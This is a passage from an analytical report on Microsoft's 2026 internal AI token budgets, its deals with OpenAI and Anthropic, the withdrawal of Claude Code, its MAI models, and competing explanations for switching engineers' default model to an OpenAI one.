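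The $24.1 billion covers both OpenAI's purchases and its revenue share. Microsoft doesn't separate them, but OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 allow a rough estimate. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. A 20% share of that revenue would be about $2.6 billion. Even if OpenAI's revenue doubled in the year to June 2026, the share would be about $5.2 billion, so most of the $24.1 billion was probably for computing.

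OpenAI plans to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). OpenAI could therefore be one of the customers waiting for the same chips that Microsoft's engineers use to run OpenAI's models, so a token budget can make financial sense even when the model itself is free.

### Microsoft's terms with Anthropic

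In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure. Microsoft also offers Claude to customers of Azure AI Foundry. In results published on 29 July, Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment.

Anthropic's commitment now appears to be larger than $30 billion. In a November 2026 filing for its planned stock market listing, the company put its minimum payments to Microsoft at $44.9 billion between November 2026 and June 2033, Sean reports. It owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only if Microsoft breaches the contract or, for part of the capacity, hasn't delivered that part. Sean also dates the contract to November 2025 but doesn't explain the difference. The companies may have enlarged the deal later, or the two figures may cover different things.

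Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum Azure spending comes to about $6.7 billion a year, more than three times what Microsoft reportedly pays Anthropic for Claude in Copilot. Anthropic owes this minimum however much Claude Microsoft buys, so the commitment doesn't make Claude cheaper for Microsoft to use. An extra Claude task adds to Microsoft's payments, but adds to its income only if it pushes Anthropic's Azure use above the minimum.

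What Microsoft pays for Claude depends on how it uses the model. When a customer buys Claude through Azure, Microsoft is a distributor. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and Microsoft's share as a sales cost, Futurum Group reports. When Microsoft builds Claude into its own Copilot, it is the buyer. The $2 billion a year is about $67 for each of Copilot's 30 million corporate users, or $5.60 a month. A licence's list price is $30 a month.

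Parekh's account of the $2 billion is about the office assistant, and it is unclear whether the figure includes GitHub Copilot. Microsoft hasn't disclosed what it pays per token when its engineers choose Claude in GitHub Copilot, so the 20% discount in the example above could be far too high or too low.

### The withdrawal of Claude Code

In December 2025, Microsoft gave thousands of employees direct access to Claude Code and encouraged them to experiment with coding. The tool quickly became popular.

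In May 2026 The Verge reported that Microsoft was cancelling most of its Claude Code licences and moving developers to GitHub's Copilot CLI. The change affected the Experiences and Devices group, which makes Windows, Microsoft 365, Outlook, Teams and Surface computers. Its engineers had until 30 June to switch. Angelo, citing The Verge, wrote that the cancellations didn't affect Microsoft's investment in Anthropic, Anthropic's Azure commitment or the sale of Claude through Foundry.

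Microsoft's stated reason was that it wanted to settle on one tool and could help shape Copilot CLI. But according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*, The Verge's sources said that saving money at the end of the financial year was also a major reason.

The stated reason is credible. Copilot CLI lacked some of Claude Code's features and was less popular inside Microsoft. Engineers who must use a tool every day will report its faults, and those at Microsoft can press GitHub to fix them. But Microsoft could have made the same argument in December, when it gave staff Claude Code. By May many more people were using Claude Code, so the bill had presumably grown.

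The deadline also fits the cost explanation. Because access ended on the last day of the financial year, nearly all the saving would fall in the following year, and divisions could leave Claude Code out of their new budgets. But the evidence for this motive comes from anonymous sources, and no published figure shows what the licences cost. Both motives could easily have played a part.

The saving also depended on which model engineers used next. Microsoft would still have had to pay Anthropic for an engineer who kept using Claude through Copilot CLI. It would have saved much more if she had also switched to an OpenAI model, as Parikh asked staff to do about a month after the deadline.

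### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft's third source is its own MAI models, which Suleyman's division trains. Microsoft pays for their research and training but owes no outside developer for using them, so each extra task costs only the computing. The same is true of OpenAI's models if Microsoft pays OpenAI no fee to run them. In that case, an MAI model is cheaper per task than an OpenAI model only if it needs less computing or can run on cheaper chips.

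On 29 July, Suleyman (2026) argued in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* that most tasks don't need the most powerful general models, and that a smaller model trained for one product can match them at much lower cost. He wrote that Microsoft had released more than a dozen models since the previous quarter, in many cases saving 50 to 90% of GPU costs. The table gives his main examples. All the figures are Microsoft's own, for its own products.

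| Model | Use | Microsoft's claim |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | Coding in Visual Studio Code | 10% lower median token use than GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a 10% higher rate of accepted code |
| The same model, trained further for Excel | Common spreadsheet tasks | Performance comparable to GPT-5.6, on older chips |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Images in PowerPoint | Up to 84% lower GPU costs than GPT-Image-2 |
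| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | Call centres | Up to 89% lower GPU costs |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, with GPT-5.4 | Computer security | 12 points above Anthropic's Mythos on the CyberGym test, at half the cost |

The largest savings are for images and speech, and "up to" means typical savings may be smaller. For coding, Suleyman claimed only a 10% reduction in tokens compared with other companies' small models. He gave no figure for GPU savings on the long agent sessions that account for much of an engineer's bill.

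The security example shows how he would combine models. A Microsoft system called MDASH uses the small MAI model for up to 90% of tasks and saves the most expensive models for the hardest 10%. This resembles Nadella's advice not to waste frontier models on everyday problems, except that the software chooses the model instead of the employee. Lamanna's group has built a similar router for Office that picks the cheapest model able to do a job well.

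Sending 90% of tasks to a small model cuts the bill by less than 90%, because the hard tasks left on the large model take more steps and so cost more. Suppose an easy task costs $1 on the large model and a hard one costs $5. Running 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones on the large model costs $140. If the small model does the easy ones for 20 cents each, the total falls to $68, a saving of 51%. Even if the small model were free, the hard tasks would still cost $50. The saving also depends on the system recognising hard tasks in advance, which is often difficult.

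Suleyman also wrote that every business must assume that any one model it depends on could disappear, whether through a security incident, a business or policy disagreement, or a geopolitical shift. He argued that companies should therefore build their software so that they can replace one model with another. Lamanna similarly warned that if Microsoft designed Copilot around one model for too long, it would come to depend on that model's particular behaviour.

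The argument favours the models that Suleyman's own division makes, so he has an interest in making it, but the risk to Microsoft is real. Its licence to OpenAI's models ends in 2032, and no comparable long-term licence to Claude is publicly known. Making Sol the default for engineers means that more people would have to switch at once if it became unavailable.

### Why the default was not an MAI model

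Microsoft hasn't publicly explained why it chose an OpenAI model over one of its own, and Parikh's quoted remarks don't mention MAI models. The most likely reason is that Microsoft had no coding model as capable as Sol in early August.

Suleyman's post supports this. He compared MAI-Code-1-Flash with two small, cheap models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and claimed results comparable to GPT-5.6's only for common Excel tasks. His security system still relied on an OpenAI model for the hardest problems. Parikh wanted a default model for the great majority of engineering work, which includes long and difficult tasks in large codebases.

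Microsoft aims for its MAI models to approach the capabilities of leading models within three to six months of those models' release, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October 2026 earnings call. Sol had been generally available for less than four weeks when the memo leaked, so on that schedule a comparable MAI model would have been due between October 2026 and January 2027.

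The release of MAI Code 2 in November made an MAI model a much more plausible default than it was in August. But Microsoft bases the saving it advertises for MAI Code 2 on customer prices, which it reportedly doesn't pay for OpenAI's models. Whether MAI Code 2 would save Microsoft money on its own engineers' work depends on how much computing each model needs to finish a task, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published those figures.

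## Why Microsoft acted: the competing explanations

Parikh told staff that Microsoft wanted more value from each token, but the passages reported in the press don't explain why the company acted in the summer of 2026. Any explanation has to cover both the divisional budget targets that began in July and the switch to GPT-5.6 Sol. Five explanations are plausible: the tools cost more than they return, rankings encouraged waste, chips are scarce, Microsoft wants staff to use its own products, or it is managing a growing expense in the usual way.

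### The tools cost more than they return

The employee who leaked the email saw the budgets as "the ultimate admission" that Microsoft can't afford unlimited staff use of its own AI products, TNW reported. The criticism is credible because Microsoft has cheap access to the models and its engineers know the tools well. If heavy use isn't worth the money at Microsoft, customers who pay list prices should expect a worse return.

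404 Media explained the wider trend similarly, writing that AI had become more expensive without always making people correspondingly more productive. Angelo quotes Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice president, as saying that his team spends far more on computing than on employees. But Catanzaro runs applied deep learning, so his team probably needs a lot of computing for its experiments, whether or not it uses coding agents.

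Microsoft can afford the AI its staff are known to use. On its earnings call of 29 July, Microsoft (2026) reported a record year to June, with revenue of more than $331 billion and operating income of more than $155 billion. If all 223,000 employees used $1,500 of tokens a month, Uber's cap for one tool, the tokens would cost $4.0 billion a year at list price, or 2.6% of operating income.

Unlimited use could cost far more. OpenAI's median researcher uses over $600 of tokens a day. If everyone at Microsoft did the same for 240 working days a year, the tokens would cost $32 billion a year at list price, about a fifth of Microsoft's operating income. So the employee is right that Microsoft can't ignore the cost of unlimited use, though that is true of any company and any expense that grows with use.

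How much time the tools have to save is a better test of whether the tokens are worth their price than record profits are, since a profitable company can still waste money. The table values an engineer's time at $100 an hour, as in the earlier examples, and assumes 160 working hours in four weeks.

| Spending over four weeks, at list prices | Hours the tools must save | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
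| $300 (median in the staff spreadsheet) | 3 | 2% |
| $975 (median for CoreAI) | 9.75 | 6% |
| $12,000 (OpenAI's median researcher) | 120 | 75% |
| $28,000 (highest entry in the spreadsheet) | 280 | 175% |

The typical Microsoft employee in the spreadsheet needs to save only three hours in four weeks to justify their AI bill. The heaviest user's bill exceeds the value of all their working hours, so saving their own time can't justify it. Their agents would have to produce extra work worth the difference.

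Controlled trials have had mixed results on whether AI saves programmers time. In early 2025 the research group METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both margins of error included no effect. METR warned that many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit.

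In a much larger set of experiments, Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, some of whom were randomly given access to GitHub Copilot. Using it raised the number of tasks they completed by about 26%, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. At the time, Copilot mainly completed code as the programmer typed, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of agents.

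These trials compare working with AI to working without it, but a budget depends on whether an engineer who spends $3,000 a month finishes enough extra software to justify spending ten times as much as a colleague. The closest evidence is the finding by Bai and colleagues that success rates levelled off as agents spent more on the same problem. That supports a narrower version of the criticism, that the tools are worth paying for only up to a point.

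OpenAI appears to have reached the opposite conclusion about its own researchers. According to IT之家's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026), the median researcher's daily use rose from $162 in July to more than $600 in mid-August, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. The average must therefore be at least $940 a day. Use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI says its researchers are shipping more code than ever, and Kelly (2026) judged in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* that the company seems willing to pay for it.

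The comparison with Microsoft is loose. OpenAI values the tokens at its public prices, but its actual costs are probably much lower. A faster route to a better model may also be worth far more to OpenAI than a faster change to Outlook is to Microsoft. And the amount of code shipped doesn't measure its value.

Parikh expected Copilot use to grow, and Nadella was still complaining in December about teams that had been slow to change. If Microsoft had concluded that the tools lose money, it should have tried to reduce total use and stopped pressing reluctant teams to adopt AI.

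### Rankings produced waste

Employees can waste money even on tools that are worth their price if they use them to raise a score, and one Microsoft engineer admitted to Gergely that they had done this. In June, Nadella said on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that there was "a lot" of tokenmaxxing at Microsoft, according to The Executive Brief's *Satya Nadella warns Microsoft employees*. Parikh later used the word "tokenmaxxing" in his memo.

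The savings could be large even if few people padded their use. In the earlier hypothetical division, 50 heavy users spend $250,000 of the $535,000 monthly total. If half of that $250,000 were padding, stopping it would save $125,000 a month, or 23% of the bill, without losing useful work.

It is unclear how common padding was. Only one Microsoft engineer is known to have described it in detail, and Nadella was referring to the overuse of powerful models, not padding. The spreadsheet's median of $300 suggests that the typical contributor wasn't running agents all night for show, although a few heavy users could have been.

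Microsoft's measures are an indirect way to stop padding. The obvious remedy is to take down the ranking, as Amazon and Meta did with theirs, but no outlet has reported whether Microsoft has done so. A divisional budget gives managers a reason to ask what their heaviest users are doing. The new default model does much less to discourage padding, because engineers can inflate their token counts with Sol as easily as with any other model.

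If padding was the main problem, token use should fall soon after employees stop believing that a high count helps them, with most of the fall among the heaviest users. The amount of finished software should stay about the same. If it also fell, that would suggest that the budgets had cut useful work as well.

### Computing capacity is scarce

Staff use of AI costs Microsoft the most when paying customers are waiting for the same chips, as they were in the summer of 2026. On the July earnings call, six days before the memo became public, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand exceeded supply in "a relatively extreme moment". Microsoft quickly sold the extra capacity it gained by getting more out of its existing chips or installing new ones sooner.

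The shortage continued into the autumn. In October, Hood said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). The table's October column draws on that article, Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release, and *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026).

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90 billion | $92.3 billion |
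| Operating income as a share of revenue | 45% | 50% |
| Azure growth over a year | 43% | 48% |
| Capital spending | $41 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Share of it for short-lived equipment, mainly processors | About two-thirds | About three-quarters |

Microsoft had forecast capital spending of more than $50 billion for the second of these quarters. Hood attributed the shortfall to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, not to weaker demand. She expected spending to pass $50 billion in the next quarter and reach about $170 billion for the calendar year.

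The cost of an internal token therefore depends on how much of the chips' capacity is in use. Let *c* be the running cost of a task, mostly electricity, and *p* the amount a customer would have paid for the same computing.

If the chips would otherwise stand idle, an engineer's task costs Microsoft *c*. If they are full, the task displaces a customer's. Microsoft would have earned *p* − *c* from the customer and instead spends *c* on the engineer, so it is worse off by *p*. When only some internal tasks displace paid work, the average cost is:

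cost of an internal task = *c* + *q*(*p* − *c*)

Here *q* is the fraction of internal tasks that displace a customer's task. The 40-call task from the earlier examples used about 3.2 million tokens and had a list price of $3.56 on Sol in early August. Suppose, with invented figures, that its electricity costs 20 cents and a customer would have paid $2.50 for the computing.

| State of the chips | Cost of the task | Cost per million tokens |
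|---|---|---|
| Idle (*q* = 0) | $0.20 | $0.06 |
| Half of internal tasks displace paid work (*q* = 0.5) | $1.35 | $0.42 |
| Full (*q* = 1) | $2.50 | $0.79 |

An employee at the $300 median could run about 84 such tasks in four weeks. These would cost Microsoft about $17 if the chips would otherwise be idle and about $210 if the chips were fully used. The spending display would presumably show the same figure either way. This difference in cost is the strongest argument for the capacity explanation.

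The cost is lower if customers wait for capacity instead of going elsewhere, because Microsoft then loses only what the delay costs it. But chips that become available later could have served other customers, so a long shortage brings the cost back towards *p*.

Staff use is also likely to be a small part of Microsoft's total computing. Even if all 223,000 employees used $1,500 of tokens a month, this would cost about $1.0 billion a quarter at list price, or 3% of Azure's $33.2 billion revenue between July and September (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Still, an extra $1 billion of sales would have raised Azure's growth from 48% to about 52%, which investors would have noticed.

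A shortage of computing capacity explains the budgets better than it explains the new default. To save chips, Microsoft could have made the default for routine work Terra, Luna or a small MAI model, all of which probably need less computing than Sol. If many engineers had been using Claude on another company's servers, moving them to Sol on Azure would have made Microsoft's shortage worse.

If a chip shortage led Microsoft to set the budgets, the company would probably also care when staff use the chips. It could let engineers run long agent jobs at night or at weekends, when customers need less capacity, but no report of the guidelines mentions such an arrangement. The budgets should also loosen as new data centres open. Microsoft said in July that it was on track to roughly double its capacity in two years.

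### Microsoft wants staff on its own products

Having its engineers work in Copilot lowers Microsoft's bill. It also helps improve the product, as the company argued when it withdrew Claude Code, and lets salespeople tell customers that Microsoft relies on Copilot.

For Microsoft, controlling the coding tool matters more than owning every model in it. On the July earnings call, Nadella, like Suleyman, argued for software that can replace one model with another, and Hood described a wider choice of models as a way to improve profit margins. Microsoft can move most engineers who work in Copilot to a cheaper model by changing one setting, but it has much less control over which model they use in Claude Code.

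But the budgets limit the use of Microsoft's own product, Copilot. A company that mainly wanted staff to use Copilot would have set budgets for rival tools, not for Copilot. In addition, the new default is an OpenAI model, and engineers can still choose Claude inside Copilot.

Microsoft doesn't seem to have given staff quite the same experience as its customers either. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that by October, 90% of queries in the company's Copilot assistant used an automatic mode that picks a model for each task, but Parikh asked engineers to keep one fixed model in GitHub Copilot. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the two products differ and the automatic mode was new.

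If this explanation is right, Microsoft should make an MAI model the staff default as soon as one is good enough, even if it saves little money. Microsoft might also exempt MAI use from the budget targets, or charge divisions less for it. MAI Code 2, released in November, makes both possible, but no one has reported either change.

### Microsoft is managing a growing expense

Companies usually set budgets for large expenses, and AI tools have only recently become a large expense. A finance department can forecast the cost of ordinary software by counting licences, but that doesn't work for tokens. Tracking small amounts of spending may cost more than it saves, but once many engineers each spend hundreds or thousands of dollars a month, a company wants at least a forecast.

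The targets began in the first month of the financial year and have no known hard cap, both of which fit this explanation well. Hood told investors in July to expect double-digit growth in revenue but only mid-to-high single-digit growth in operating expenses. She named computing for research and development among the main causes of rising expenses. That category probably also includes training MAI models, so it doesn't show how much staff spend on tokens.

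Microsoft was giving customers similar advice. Hood said on the same call that everyone would need to see and manage token spending in all their business processes. In October, Nadella told investors that he didn't want customers to feel they were "token-maxxing", because "that doesn't serve anybody's purpose". From 1 December, smaller businesses using Microsoft 365 Copilot got a default limit of 4,000 credits, or about $40, per user per month, Millward reports. The customer's supplier can change this limit or set it to zero.

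Microsoft was more explicit about the cost at Ignite, its annual conference for business customers, on 17 November. *Meter Made* (Shelton, 2026) describes a demonstration there by Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business. He had used Copilot to research and outline a talk, build the slides and a spreadsheet, and program a 3D demonstration. The work took two hours and used about 10,000 credits, or "a hundred dollars worth of tokens". That is two and a half times the default monthly limit for a user at a smaller business.

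Shelton, who advises companies on their contracts with Microsoft, calculated what this would cost a customer with 6,000 Copilot licences. At $30 a month each, the licences cost $2.16 million a year. If one employee in ten used $100 of credits a week on such work, that would add $3.12 million a year. If every employee did, it would add $31.2 million. Shelton argues that a session can be good value for one person, but that no finance department would approve the bill if the whole workforce did the same.

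Less than an hour after Althoff's demonstration, Suleyman told the audience that customers' finance and technology chiefs complain about token spending "going through the roof". At the prices of the most powerful models, he said, "the math just isn't sustainable". He offered Microsoft's cheaper models as the solution. Shelton objected that a lower price per token does not reduce the number of tokens people use. Microsoft also demonstrated spending limits for agents, departments and individuals, along with hard caps that stop its own agents.

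Suleyman had models to sell, and he was describing customers' complaints, not Microsoft's own bill. Ignite took place more than three months after the memo became public, so it can't show what executives were thinking in July. But it does make the leaker's "admission" less remarkable, because by November Microsoft was openly telling customers that heavy use is expensive and selling them ways to limit it.

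This explanation fits almost any budget, which weakens it. A company can start ordinary cost control because it has found waste, chips are scarce or a bill has passed some threshold. Ordinary cost control also does not explain why Microsoft chose Sol over the cheaper Terra. If this explanation is right, the targets should rise as staff find more useful work for agents, and Microsoft should keep encouraging people to use AI. Finance staff should also get better at forecasting the bill, even if it keeps growing.

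### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these explanations reinforce one another. A chip shortage makes padding more expensive, and both give the finance department a reason to set budgets. Keeping staff in Copilot makes their spending easier to track and lets Microsoft change the model they use. These explanations are also compatible with the view that the last tokens an engineer uses aren't worth their price. The main conflict is between the claim that the tools lose money overall and the claim that they pay for themselves once people stop padding their use.

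The most useful evidence would be how Microsoft changes the divisional targets once it has enough chips for its customers, and what happens to token use and finished work.

| What happens | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Microsoft lowers the targets and stops pressing staff to use AI | The tools cost more than they return |
| Heavy users cut back and the amount of finished work holds steady | Rankings produced waste |
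| Microsoft relaxes the targets soon after the shortage ends | Capacity was scarce |
| Use of MAI models stops counting towards the targets | Microsoft wants staff on its own products |
| The targets keep rising with useful work, whether or not chips are scarce | Ordinary cost control |

Microsoft hasn't published the targets or any measure of its engineers' finished work. In late October, Hood still described a shortage.
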